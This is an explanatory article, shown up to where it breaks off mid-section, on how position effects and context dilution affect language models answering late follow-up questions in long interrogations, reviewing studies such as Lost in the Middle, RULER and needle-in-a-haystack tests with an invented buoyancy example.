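# Position effects and context dilution in long interrogations of language models

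## What does a model have to do to answer a late follow-up question?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do not use every part of a long text equally well. Whether a model answers a question correctly can depend on where the relevant statement appears in the text, which is called a position effect. It can also depend on how much other text surrounds that statement. As the other text grows, the relevant part becomes a smaller share of what the model has to process, which is called context dilution. Both effects matter when someone interrogates a model by asking a series of questions and follow-ups to find out whether it understands a subject. The transcript grows with every turn, so a model that answered well at the start may answer badly an hour later for reasons that have little to do with the subject.

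Examiners put up with long transcripts because a good first answer proves little. Training texts contain definitions of most concepts worth asking about, and a model can reproduce one. Many items in standard question sets test no more than this, according to *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for researchers. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to use them. The definitions were right 94.2% of the time. Yet models that had defined a concept correctly still failed about 40% of the tasks that asked for an example of it, and about 40% of those that asked for a change to an existing example. On yes-or-no questions about whether something was an instance of the concept, they erred roughly 27% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.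 These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may well do better, but a model can still recite a correct explanation and then fail a later question about it.

In *LLM-as-an-Interviewer*, Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) built follow-up questions into an automated test in which one model interviews another. The interviewer asks for the reasoning behind an answer, for further facts, or for a new answer under changed conditions. The team wanted these questions to show why a model had failed and what its first answer had left out, more than to rank models.

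### What the model reads before each reply

A model processes text in tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words, single characters or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the length of an English token as about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. The ratio varies between models. Anthropic reports that the same text comes to about 30% more tokens on its newest large models than on those before Claude Opus 4.7. The model writes its answer one token at a time, adding each token to the text it uses to compute the next.

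A model's context is all the text it can use when it produces a reply, including earlier turns and any hidden instructions from the company that runs the chatbot. The context window is the maximum length of that text. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports that developers often trained earlier models with windows of only 512 to 2,048 tokens. Anthropic's *Context windows* now lists a million tokens for most of its current models.

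A language model normally keeps no memory between turns of a chat. OpenAI describes each request to its models as "independent and stateless". To answer a late follow-up question, the model has to read the whole transcript again, including its own earlier replies, which the software sends along with every new message. If each question runs to 60 words and each answer to 240, a turn adds about 400 tokens, so at turn 45 the model rereads some 17,600 tokens of earlier conversation. That fills around 2% of a million-token context window.

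In much longer sessions, the text the model reads can differ from the text on the examiner's screen. Some chat interfaces drop the oldest messages first. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans* explains that on paid plans with code execution switched on, the software summarizes earlier messages as the conversation approaches the context limit. A summary may not preserve a statement's exact wording, and the model cannot find a statement that is no longer in its context at all.

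A model does not necessarily use every statement in its context. Most language models are Transformers, whose central operation is attention. To produce the next token, the model compares a list of numbers representing the current position with a list for each earlier token. Each comparison yields a score, and a formula converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The model then blends information from the earlier tokens in proportion to their weights, so a token with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing. The model does this in many parallel units and successive layers, each with its own weights. The weights depend on comparisons the model learned to make in training, not on a programmer's rule that a certain sentence from turn 3 should count at turn 45.

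### An interrogation about buoyancy

In an invented interrogation about buoyancy, the examiner asks at turn 3 why things float, and the model states Archimedes' principle, that a fluid pushes a body upward with a force equal to the weight of the fluid the body displaces. At turn 17 the examiner points out that the upward push comes from fluid pressing on the underside of the body, and asks about a block that sits so tightly on the floor of a tank that no water gets beneath it. The model accepts that the principle holds only where the fluid can reach the underside. The conversation then moves on to ships, submarines, balloons and ice.

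At turn 45 the examiner describes a straight-sided cork plug in the drain of a full bath, with air in the pipe below, and asks whether the water will lift it according to "your principle, as qualified". The model replies that cork is lighter than water, so the upward force exceeds the plug's weight and the plug will rise. This is wrong because no water reaches the underside of the plug, and the water above presses it down.

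To answer correctly, the model had to find two statements in a text that by then held more than forty other exchanges. It had to use the qualification to restrict the principle, then apply the result to a case that neither statement mentions. It also needed some grasp of how buoyancy depends on pressure from below, which makes a plug with air under it the same sort of case as a block sealed to the floor. Researchers commonly split work on long texts into finding the evidence and using it, as Du, Tian and colleagues point out in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025). The first step is called retrieval, which here means locating and reproducing a statement in the context, not using a search engine.

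A wrong answer is a retrieval failure if the model gave it because it did not find a needed statement in the context, or confused that statement with another. The reply about the cork fits this description well, since applying the principle from turn 3 without the qualification from turn 17 produces the same answer. The qualification is also well inside the transcript, where some models retrieve information less reliably than at either end. An example of confusion would be if the examiner had proposed a different qualification at turn 22, about salt water, and then withdrawn it, but the model applied it instead of the one from turn 17.

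A length failure is less obvious. The model can retrieve both statements and recite them on request, but it answers wrongly in a long transcript and correctly when the same material is in a short one. Du and colleagues padded 1,000 multiple-choice problems with irrelevant text to 30,000 tokens. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, could still recite 970 of the problems without error, but its accuracy in solving them fell by 24.2%. Because the team tested reciting and solving in separate runs, the result shows that the model could retrieve the problems when asked, but not whether it did so while solving them.

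A conceptual failure persists even when a short context contains everything the model needs. To test for one, the examiner opens a new conversation and supplies only the principle, the qualification and the plug. If the model still says the cork rises to the surface, lost text cannot explain the error. The reply could be identical in all three cases, so the examiner has to tell them apart by changing the conditions rather than by studying the reply.

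In *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox*, Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked fourteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, research-level science questions and varied the amount of help supplied.

| What the model received | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 55.9% |
| The question and the concepts needed to solve it | 75.4% |
| The question and documents containing those concepts | 62.9% |
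| The same documents mixed with others on the same topic | 51.2% |

Scores fell 12.5 points when the models had to find the concepts in documents, and nearly 12 more when distracting documents were added. Truncation may account for some of this loss, because the team cut the middle out of texts longer than 30,000 characters and may have removed passages the models needed. It did not affect the 75.4% score, which the models got when they were given every concept and had nothing to search for. They still missed about a quarter of the questions, often because they named the right concept but failed to carry it out as a procedure. "Conceptual failure" therefore covers failing to apply a concept as well as missing it.

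Examiners also have to confirm that an answer is wrong before they ask which step failed. *MemFail* (2026), a set of stress tests for the memory systems that developers attach to models, includes a character named Marek, who gives his carved wooden coin only to people he has been friends with for at least seven years. When a user who had known Marek for eight years asked whether they would get the coin, the system retrieved the seven-year rule and the model answered "Probably — but not guaranteed." The paper classes this as a reasoning failure, but the hedge looks correct. The rule sets a minimum without promising the coin to everyone who meets it, and the stored version had been reworded to say that Marek is "usually ready" to part with the coin.

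### Questions that depend on the transcript

To answer a question about "your principle, as qualified", the model has to use what it wrote earlier. If the examiner had instead asked at turn 45 why a steel ship floats, the model could have answered without the first 44 turns. A question is transcript-dependent if its answer depends on something from earlier in the interrogation, and transcript-independent if the model can answer it from training alone. Experimenters measure the difference by asking the same questions with and without the text. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-Turbo, a 2023 model, answered 56.1% of a set of factual questions correctly with no documents and 88.3% when given the one document that contained the answer.

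A retrieval failure is possible only when a question depends on the transcript. It also helps to check that the transcript contains the statement the question refers to. Kim and colleagues point to a fixed two-question test in which some second questions ask the model to explain a numbered example from its previous response. If the model gave no such example, there is nothing for it to retrieve.

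Long contexts can also hurt answers to questions that don't depend on the transcript. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Cheng and colleagues that irrelevant text before a question made six models fail to use an answer they had from training in over 60% of cases. Ying and colleagues found a milder effect, and not in every model. With the full mixture of documents added, Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 64.2% to 53.7%, while GPT-5.2's rose from 65.8% to 71.1%.

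Many real questions draw on both sources, including the one about the cork plug. The qualification from turn 17 is ordinary physics, so a model could answer the plug question correctly from training without finding turn 17. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Flash on multiple-choice questions written to depend on a particular definition, and the model reached 97% accuracy with the definition and 70% without it. A correct answer at turn 45 would therefore have been weak evidence that the model had retrieved anything.

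Training can also lead a model to drop the qualification, since the short textbook version of Archimedes' principle usually omits it. In *Harnessing the Unseen*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2025) gave two small models passages that contradicted an answer the models had learned in training, then padded the passages with irrelevant text. As the padding grew, the models fell back more often on the trained answer. The study doesn't show whether the large models of 2026 do the same. If they do, a model that applies the qualification correctly when the two statements are side by side could still revert to the textbook version at turn 45 of a long enough transcript.

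## Does it matter where in the text a statement stands?

In the buoyancy interrogation, the principle came near the start of the transcript and the qualification well inside it. Liu and colleagues showed in 2023 that such a difference in position can determine whether a model answers correctly. They took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google and that a paragraph of Wikipedia answers. They gave the model each question with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer. A search program had picked the other passages because they seemed relevant to the question. The team then varied the position of the passage containing the answer and checked whether the model's reply included a correct answer.

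They also tested each model with no passages, so that it had to answer from training (the closed-book control), and with only the right passage (the oracle control). With twenty passages, three of the models scored as follows.

| Where the right passage stood | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Claude-1.3 | LongChat-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No passages given | 56.1% | 48.3% | 35.0% |
| 1st of 20 | 75.8% | 59.9% | 68.6% |
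| 5th | 57.2% | 55.9% | 57.4% |
| 10th | 53.8% | 56.8% | 55.3% |
| 15th | 55.4% | 57.2% | 52.5% |
| 20th | 63.2% | 60.1% | 55.0% |
| Right passage alone | 88.3% | 76.1% | 83.4% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell by 22 points when the right passage moved from first place to tenth. With that passage in tenth or fifteenth place, the model did worse than with no passages at all. With thirty passages, the accuracy of the version with a longer context window dropped to 50.5%. Accuracy is higher when the right passage is near the beginning or end than when it is in between, a U-shaped pattern known as "lost in the middle". Psychologists have found a similar pattern in people, who remember the first and last items of a list best.

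Claude-1.3's curve is much flatter, with only 4.2 points between its best and worst positions. But even with the right passage in the best position, it scored 16 points lower than with that passage alone, so adding the nineteen other passages lowered its score far more than a bad position did. LongChat-13B, a small open model, did well only when the right passage came first. GPT-3.5-Turbo's famous curve was the most extreme of those the team measured with twenty passages.

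One possible explanation is that models learn to give early search results more weight because results are usually sorted by relevance. The team shuffled the passages that didn't contain the answer and stated in the prompt that the order was random. Accuracy fell slightly when the answer was at the start and rose slightly elsewhere, but the U-shape remained. Replacing these passages, which resembled relevant ones, with random Wikipedia passages raised accuracy, but position still mattered. A larger context window didn't help either. On texts that fit both, the 4,000-token and 16,000-token versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo had nearly the same accuracy at each position.

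The team also tried a task with almost no language in it. They gave the models a list of 75, 140 or 300 pairs of long random identifiers and asked which identifier was paired with a given one. The longest lists were about 15,000 tokens. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect at every length, while the accuracy of the 16,000-token version of GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6% when the pair was at the worst position in the list. When the team stated the request before the list as well as after it, that model got everything right. Repeating the request in this way barely changed the results with Wikipedia passages.

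Claude-1.3 could copy a random string from anywhere in a long list, but it struggled to use a passage of ordinary English placed among nineteen others. So a model that can repeat turn 17 word for word may not use it when a later question calls for it. A model can also score low because it gives the wrong kind of answer. When the identifier came at the start of the list, LongChat-13B tended to write code to look up the string paired with it instead of giving that string.

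### Why later studies disagreed

Several later teams looked for the dip in the middle and did not find it, or found it only at a single length. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, noticed that the studies that did find it had used texts of up to about 6,000 tokens, while one that found nothing had used about 100,000. There were other differences. Some studies spread the evidence over the whole text, and others asked questions that models could partly answer from training, both of which would blur an effect of position. But the team suspected that what mattered most was how full the context window was. They measured this as relative length:

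L_rel = L_input / L_max

L_input is the length of the text and L_max is the size of the window, both in tokens. A text of 6,000 tokens fills three-quarters of an 8,000-token window but under 5% of a 128,000-token one.

The team tested six open models with windows from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. They put a few relevant statements at the start, middle or end of irrelevant text, and filled between 6% and 100% of each window. To measure the strength of the middle effect, they used this formula, where "acc" stands for accuracy:

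LiMi = (acc_first − acc_middle) + (acc_last − acc_middle)

This applies only if the model does better at both ends than in the middle. Otherwise, LiMi is zero. Taken separately, the left-hand bracket measures the advantage of the start (PriMi), and the right-hand bracket measures the advantage of the end (ReCi). Both can be negative.

If tenth place counts as the middle, the results in the table above give a LiMi of 31.4 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo, 6.4 for Claude-1.3 and zero for LongChat-13B. LongChat-13B gets zero because it did 0.3 points worse at the end than in the middle, but its score fell by more than 13 points when the right passage was moved from the start to the middle. A model with a LiMi of zero can therefore still do much worse in the middle than at the start.

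Veseli and colleagues found that all six models showed the U-shape while the text filled up to about half the window. Beyond that point the dip in the middle faded, but only because accuracy at the start dropped to the level of the middle or below it, while accuracy at the end held up. With its window full, Llama-3-70B did best on statements at the end, less well on those in the middle and worst on those at the start. The teams that found no dip in very long texts may well have been right, but the missing dip is no improvement if the model also handles the opening turns poorly. The trend was similar for factual questions that the models could answer only with the help of a Wikipedia page.

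The windows in this study were small by today's standards. At turn 45, the buoyancy transcript would fill 55% of a 32,000-token window, just past the point where models begin to handle the start of the text less well. It would fill 2% of a million-token window, which is less than the smallest share the team tested. Filling half of that window would take 1,250 turns at 400 tokens each.

### Finding a statement and reasoning from it

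Veseli and colleagues also asked whether position affects reasoning directly, or only by making statements harder to find. They took 400 short texts from existing tests, each with a yes-or-no question that requires reasoning, and wrote a matching retrieval question for each. In one text, Julie is younger than Julian and Samantha is younger than Julie. The retrieval question is whether Julie is younger than Julian, which is stated in the text. The reasoning question is whether Samantha is younger than Julian, which the model has to work out. Other texts involved the colors of rooms, applying a simple rule, and objects moving between boxes.

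When a model got the retrieval question wrong, it answered the matching reasoning question correctly only 35% to 52% of the time, depending on the model. When it got the retrieval question right, this rose to between 72% and 82%. Reasoning accuracy dropped sharply for statements in the middle of the text after a failed retrieval, but it varied much less with position after a successful one, and for Mistral-Small-24B it was almost the same everywhere. Position seems to harm reasoning mostly by making the statement harder to find.

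The evidence for this is good but has two weaknesses. In the examples that the paper prints, both questions of a pair have the same correct answer. A model that answers "no" whenever it can't find the relevant text would therefore get both right or both wrong, and the two scores would be correlated even if neither depended on the other. This might also explain why four of the six models did clearly worse than chance after a failed retrieval. The retrieval question also covers only part of what the reasoning question needs, so a correct answer to it doesn't prove that the model found everything.

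Longer texts sometimes hurt a model's reasoning even when retrieval succeeded. On the box puzzles, Llama-3.3-70B reasoned correctly 88% of the time when it saw the puzzle alone, but 55% of the time in the longer texts when it had answered the retrieval question correctly. Llama-3.1-70B showed no such loss, scoring 60% on the puzzle alone and 66% in the longer texts after a correct retrieval. So for some models, a correct answer to "what did we say at turn 17?" makes it unlikely that position caused a reasoning error, but length may still have caused it.

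### Do the models of 2026 still have the problem?

In October 2026, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the twenty-passage test with eight newer models. They used 500 questions in each of four languages and put the right passage in the same five places as the 2023 study. Their measure is simpler than LiMi:

Δ = highest accuracy at any position − lowest accuracy at any position

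For GPT-3.5-Turbo in 2023, Δ was 22.0 points. For GPT-5.2 in English it was 2.1, and for DeepSeek-V4, an open Chinese model, 2.7. The smallest model in the test, Qwen3-1.7B, had a gap of 6.8. Two points is about ten questions out of 500. Some of that is probably chance, since Δ compares the best position with the worst and so comes out above zero even if position has no effect. Most of the models still did a little better at the ends than in the middle.

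The gap was often larger in other languages. In Arabic, it was 6.2 points for DeepSeek-V4, though only 1.2 for GPT-5.2. Thinking mode, in which a model reasons at length before answering, made the curves of DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4 even flatter. Li and colleagues describe such models as "nearly immune" to position. They looked at 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with thinking than without. Without thinking, the model had failed to resolve contradictions between passages in 38.4% of these questions and had missed the most relevant passage in 27.7%. The team could not explain the rest.

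These results are encouraging, but the texts were probably short. The paper gives no token counts. The twenty passages in the 2023 study were at most 100 tokens each and came to about 2,950 tokens with the question. Unless the new passages were much longer, these texts were also a few thousand tokens long. An interrogation produces about that much in its first ten turns, so the study provides little evidence about turn 45.

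The wrong passages were also easier to dismiss. Li and colleagues drew them at random, while the 2023 study used lookalikes. Yen, Gao and colleagues (2024) also used lookalikes in *HELMET*, a set of tests for texts of up to 128,000 tokens, because they found random passages less realistic and less challenging. They also placed the right passage at six evenly spaced positions in three of their question sets. Lookalikes are the better model of an interrogation because most of the surrounding turns concern the same subject. Forty turns about buoyancy, for example, contain many statements that resemble the qualification from turn 17.

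Position can also matter in very short texts if the examiner offers a choice of answers. Li and colleagues gave the models multiple-choice questions with the correct answer always under A, then always under B, and so on. GPT-5.2's accuracy in English varied by 3.6 points depending on the letter when it was prompted to think step by step. In Chinese it varied by 20.8 points, far more than in any of the tests with twenty passages.

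### Evidence from longer texts

*General Decision Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), another paper from October 2026, found that the dip in the middle persisted. It tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a commercial model that picks from a list of options instead of writing text. The test was BABILong, which scatters simple facts through long background text, with contexts of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. All three models did worst when the sentence they needed was near the middle, where Jev's accuracy was 80.4%.

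This team divided the text into five equal stretches and grouped the questions by where the sentence already stood, instead of moving it, so each stretch had its own questions. If harder questions had landed in the middle by chance, all three models would have done worse there, because they answered the same questions. The team also combined the results for the three text lengths, so the result doesn't show whether the dip in the middle grows with text length. This is weaker evidence than an experiment that moves a statement and changes nothing else, but it comes from texts nearly as long as the buoyancy transcript.

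The two October papers don't really contradict each other. A large model can be almost equally accurate at every position across a few thousand tokens of unrelated passages and still be less accurate in the middle of a longer text. The size of the drop also depends on the task. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), some 2026 models failed most of the time when a whole problem was placed in the middle among similar ones, though repeating the problem at the end restored their accuracy in texts of 8,000 tokens.

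Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MGAL*, tested twelve models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 (both from 2025), on still longer texts, United Nations reports of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. The reports used for questions about a single paragraph averaged about 24,000 tokens, the length of a 60-turn interrogation. The models were least accurate when the answer was in the middle, and the same was true when they had to write a missing paragraph.

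When they had to choose the sentence that filled a gap, however, most models did best in the middle. The team thinks this is because opening and closing sentences of reports sound alike, whereas sentences in between contain names and details that also appear in the neighboring text. The models could match those details without following the argument. Their average accuracy on this task was only 21%, but the result is still a useful warning to examiners that the content of a turn can matter more than its position. A qualification that names an object from the tank example may be easier to find at turn 17 than a vague one at turn 3.

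*MGAL* also moved the instructions for the gap task, which normally came after the report. Accuracy rose for gaps near the instructions and fell for those further away. In an interrogation, the newest question always comes last, so recent turns have the advantage of being close to it.

### Architecture and prompt layout

Most of these models are Transformers, which rely on attention. State-space models instead compress what they have read into a running summary. In *Mixing Matters*, Behera, Solanki and Anand (2026) compared a Transformer with two state-space models of similar size trained on the same text. Using 800 questions from the 2023 study, they put the correct passage in each of ten positions among nine fixed lookalikes.

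The Transformer did 5.2 points better at the start than in the middle and 7.5 points better at the end. The state-space models had a similar or larger advantage at the end, 7.7 and 10.5 points, but none at the start. To test whether attention explains this difference, the team compared a pure state-space model with a hybrid that adds some attention layers. The hybrid's advantage at the start was 1.9 points larger, but the margin of error ran from −0.6 to 4.4, so the true difference could be zero. The experiment doesn't establish why the curves take these shapes.

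Behera and colleagues found that rewriting the prompt changed the position curves as much as switching to another kind of model. When they put the question before the passages as well as after them, a state-space model that had shown no advantage at the start gained one of 10.3 points. A different prompt template cut the Transformer's advantage at the start from 7.0 points to 0.5. These tests used only 200 questions and small models, with 2.7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), so the exact figures probably don't carry over to GPT-5.2. But the position curve depends partly on the prompt, which makes it hard to treat as a property of the model alone.

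### Which turns of a transcript are at risk?

In a small or older Transformer, the middle turns are at risk while the transcript fills less than about half the window, and the opening turns are at risk too once it fills more. With a 32,000-token window, both the principle from turn 3 and the qualification from turn 17 would be at risk at turn 45, and only the last few turns would be fairly safe. In a small state-space model, the opening turns have no special protection at any length, so all but the most recent turns are at risk.

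For large models of 2026, a statement's position has little effect on accuracy in about the first ten turns, at least in English, and even less if the model thinks before answering. Studies of longer texts suggest that accuracy dips again for statements in the middle once the text reaches somewhere between 4,000 and 30,000 tokens. At turn 45, the model is therefore at some risk of overlooking a statement from turn 17, and at less risk of overlooking one from turn 3. If the half-window rule holds for windows of a million tokens, which none of these studies tested, accuracy on the opening turns should not drop merely because the window is filling up. The flat curves of thinking models also come from short texts, so they are not a reliable guide to turn 45.

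An examiner who counts turns can misjudge where a statement stands in the context, because any hidden instructions come before turn 1. If those instructions take up 10,000 tokens, then by turn 45, turn 3 is about 40% of the way into the context and turn 17 about 60%.

The size of the position effect matters as much as where in the text it occurs. When a passage was moved from the start to the middle, GPT-3.5-Turbo lost nearly three in ten of its correct answers. If the same move lowers a current model's accuracy by three percentage points, it causes about three more wrong answers in a hundred, and an examiner who blames position for a single wrong answer at turn 45 will usually be mistaken.

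## What do needle tests and RULER measure?

The size of a context window shows only how much text a model can take in. To test how much of that text the model can use, researchers hide a statement in it and ask a question that depends on the statement. Scores vary widely with the design of the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores above 90% on one such test and 50% or less on another with texts of the same length, so a score means little unless one knows what the model had to do.

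### A sentence hidden in essays

The best-known needle test is Greg Kamradt's *Needle In A Haystack* (November 2023). A script fills the context to a chosen length with background text, the haystack. It inserts an unrelated sentence, the needle, at a chosen depth, which is the share of the text that comes before it. The model reads the whole text and answers a question about the needle, and a grader, usually another model, scores the answer. The script repeats this for every combination of length and depth, producing a grid of scores.

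Kamradt's slides, *LLM Context Length Testing*, show the first two grids. The GPT-4 grid covers 15 lengths, from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens, and 15 depths, and most of its 225 cells are perfect. GPT-4 began to slip only in very long texts, when the needle was between 10% and 50% of the way down. Claude 2.1, which had a window of 200,000 tokens, was tested on a finer grid of 35 by 35 and did worse, with accuracy falling steadily as the text grew. The Decoder's *Anthropic's best Claude 2.1 feature suffers the same fate as GPT-4 Turbo* describes a sharp drop above about 90,000 tokens, though the model still found nearly every needle at the very start or end. Kamradt ran the longer GPT-4 texts twice and the others apparently once, so a single bad cell could be chance, but a whole region of bad cells is harder to explain that way.

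The closest thing to a needle test in the buoyancy interrogation would be to ask at turn 45, "What did we say about the block on the floor of the tank?" That question names what the model has to look for. The question about the cork plug mentions neither the block nor the tank, so a model could pass a needle test on turn 17 and still overlook that turn when asked about the plug.

### The Claude 2.1 episode

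In early December 2023, Claude 2.1's developer, Anthropic, published a rerun suggesting that the model's poor grid might not mean it lost track of long texts. The needle was a statement that the best thing to do in San Francisco is eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day, and the haystack was Paul Graham's essays about startups. Claude 2.1 scored 27%. When the testers asked for the most fun thing to do in San Francisco, it tended to reply that the essay gave no definitive answer, according to flyingpenguin's *Anthropic Claude Rated for Incorrect Answers and False Claims*.

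The reply makes some sense, because the needle names the best thing to do, not the most fun one, and a stray remark about sandwiches is an odd basis for an answer. AI Sidequest's *Claude fights back against "one weird trick"* quotes Anthropic's explanation that it had trained the model not to answer from a document that doesn't justify the answer. An out-of-place sentence seemed to trigger the same caution. In another example, from The Decoder's *Anthropic's long context "prompt hack" shows the weirdness of LLMs*, the testers inserted a line declaring a "National Needle Hunting Day" into a legal text, and the model refused to recognize the holiday.

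The testers raised Claude 2.1's score by starting its reply with the words "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:" and letting the model continue from there. Willison (2023) reports in *6th December 2023* that the score rose from 27% to 98%. The model, the needle and the essays were the same, so the low score had mostly measured whether the model was willing to answer from what it found, rather than what it could find.

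Unwillingness may not fully explain the results, though. The added line also tells the model to look for a relevant sentence, which could improve its search, and The Decoder notes that the line also helped with sentences that did fit their surroundings. Unwillingness alone also doesn't explain why Claude 2.1 did worse in longer texts and better when the needle was near the beginning or end. The model may have been more reluctant to rely on a sentence when more text surrounded it, or it may have missed some needles that the added line helped it find.

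An examiner can run into the same problem. If a model says at turn 45 that the conversation never settled a point, it may have found the relevant turn and judged it inconclusive. The examiner can easily check whether it did by asking it to quote the most relevant earlier statement before it answers.

*One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024), a set of questions about whole novels, raises other objections to needle tests: a needle can hold only a little evidence, it has no connection with the text around it, and the task is too artificial to predict performance on real ones. According to the paper, an unrelated needle is easier to retrieve, while Anthropic found that it made Claude 2.1 less likely to answer. Both can be true, because a sentence that stands out is easy to find and also easy to distrust. A qualification in an interrogation belongs to the discussion, so a model has little reason to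 distrust it, but it may be hard to find among forty turns on the same subject.

### Four kinds of task in RULER

By 2024, most models with long windows were nearly perfect on the plain needle test, so it no longer distinguished between them. Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024) at Nvidia built a harder set of tests, *RULER*, and ran 17 models on 13 tasks at six lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, with 500 examples for each task at each length. A program generates the examples, so the team could adjust their length and difficulty, and the models could get little help from what they had learned in training. The tasks belong to four families, each with a rough counterpart in an interrogation.

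| Family | What the model has to do | A similar question from an examiner |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Find one or more needles, sometimes among decoys of the same form | "Which qualification did we keep, and which did I withdraw?" |
| Multi-hop tracing | Follow a chain of statements that refer to one another | "Does your principle, as qualified, apply here?" |
| Aggregation | Find the most frequent words in a long list | "Which objection have I raised most often?" |
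| Question answering | Answer from one paragraph among many others | "What does the article I pasted in say about ballast?" |

The decoys make the retrieval tasks much more like an interrogation than Kamradt's test is. A typical needle gives a "special magic number" for one keyword, and a decoy gives a different number for a different keyword. In the hardest version, the whole haystack consists of decoys. An interrogation can contain decoys too, such as the qualification about salt water that the examiner proposes at turn 22 and then withdraws.

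Multi-hop tracing comes closest to the cork question. The team calls the task variable tracking, and a small example from the paper contains six statements:

- X1 = 12345
- Y1 = 54321
- X2 = X1
- Y2 = Y1
- X3 = X2
- Y3 = Y2

In the test, the statements are scattered through a long stretch of filler, and the model has to name every variable with the value 12345. The correct answer is X1, X2 and X3, but only the statement about X1 contains that number, so a search for it finds just one of the three. To find the others, the model has to use the statement that sets X2 equal to X1, then follow X2 to X3. The Y statements have the same form but lead to the wrong number.

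Errors build up along a chain. If a model catches each of the three statements 95% of the time, and its misses are independent, it catches all three only 0.95³ = 86% of the time. At turn 45 of the buoyancy interrogation, "your principle, as qualified" forms a similar chain, from the question to the qualification at turn 17 and then to the principle at turn 3. But variable tracking doesn't require the model to understand what the statements mean, or to decide whether a cork plug is the same sort of case as a sealed block. The scoring also counts only how many of the correct names appear in the reply, so a model that listed all six variables would get full marks.

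### Effective context length

RULER is best known for a single figure, the effective context length. Hsieh and colleagues average a model's accuracy over the 13 tasks at each length and find the greatest length at which the average reaches a fixed pass mark:

L_eff = the largest L for which A(L) ≥ 85.6%

A(L) is the average accuracy on texts of L tokens. The pass mark is the score of Llama-2-7B, a small open model from 2023, on texts of 4,000 tokens, the most its window could hold. A model's effective length is the length up to which it does at least as well as Llama-2-7B did on these short texts. Some of the results follow.

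| Model | Advertised window | Effective length | Accuracy at 4,000 tokens | At 32,000 | At 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 million | over 128,000 | 96.7% | 95.9% | 94.4% |
| GPT-4 | 128,000 | 64,000 | 96.6% | 93.2% | 81.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 128,000 | 64,000 | 96.5% | 94.8% | 66.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128,000 | 32,000 | 95.5% | 87.4% | 77.0% |
| Qwen2 72B | 128,000 | 32,000 | 96.9% | 94.1% | 53.7% |
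| LWM 7B | 1 million | under 4,000 | 82.3% | 69.1% | 65.0% |

All 17 models had advertised windows of at least 32,000 tokens, and ten of them passed at that length. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro passed at the longest length in the test. These models are more than two years old, and current ones would do far better, but the table still shows what an examiner can and can't learn from the figure.

The pass mark is arbitrary, and small differences near it have large effects. Llama 3.1 8B scored 84.7% at 64,000 tokens, 0.9 points below the mark, so its effective length is 32,000 instead of 64,000. Effective length also combines how good a model is on short texts with how quickly it gets worse on long ones. LWM lost only 17 points between the shortest and longest texts, less than half the loss of Qwen2, but it gets the worst rating in the table because it was below the mark even on the shortest texts.

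A model with a longer effective length can still score worse on a longer text. Llama 3.1 70B scored higher than Llama 3.1 8B at every length up to 64,000 tokens, but 10 points lower at 128,000. If the developer publishes the model's accuracy at the length a user needs, that figure is more informative than the effective length.

Twelve of the 17 models passed at 16,000 tokens, which is close to the length of the buoyancy transcript at turn 45. But a model can pass and still get one answer in seven wrong, so passing doesn't mean that it will find turn 17.

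### How models fail on RULER

Hsieh and colleagues analyzed the errors of Yi-34B, an open model with a window of 200,000 tokens, on texts of up to 256,000 tokens. Yi was almost perfect on the plain needle test. When they filled the haystack with decoys, its accuracy fell by about 40 points at the longest length, and it often returned a number located near the right one in the text. When it had to look up eight needles instead of one, its accuracy fell by about 15 points.

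Some of the other errors would look like ignorance in an interrogation. With enough irrelevant paragraphs around the relevant one, Yi answered factual questions little better than it did with no text at all. Some of its wrong answers were the same ones it gave without the text, because it had fallen back on what it learned in training. An examiner would get a confident textbook answer that ignored the last hour of conversation, much like the reply about the cork.

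Yi also copied from the prompt in one aggregation task, where the model saw a worked example and then had to find the ten most common words in a new list. At 128,000 tokens, over 80% of Yi's output was a string copied from the example, which never happened in short texts. Mistral-7B instead answered with "the", "an" and "a", which are common in English but not in the list. Both models could do the task in a short text, so they failed because of the length, not because they couldn't understand the instructions.

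RULER reports one score for each length and none for depth, so it cannot show whether a model loses statements in the middle. The paper acknowledges this gap. It also acknowledges that there was no way to confirm that tracing variables or counting words predicts how well a model handles real documents, and it recommends realistic tests such as *One Thousand and One Pairs* over RULER.

### Questions that share no words with the answer

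In nearly all these tasks, the question repeats a word from the needle, so a model asked for the magic number for "long-context" can search for "long-context". NoLiMa (Modarressi et al., 2025), short for "no literal matching", removes this help. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), which uses NoLiMa, gives an example where the needle is "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House" and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The text doesn't mention that the opera house is in Dresden, so the model has to supply that fact from training and recognize that the sentence about Yuki answers the question.

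This is much harder for small models. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) tested two of them on NoLiMa and a more conventional question-answering task.

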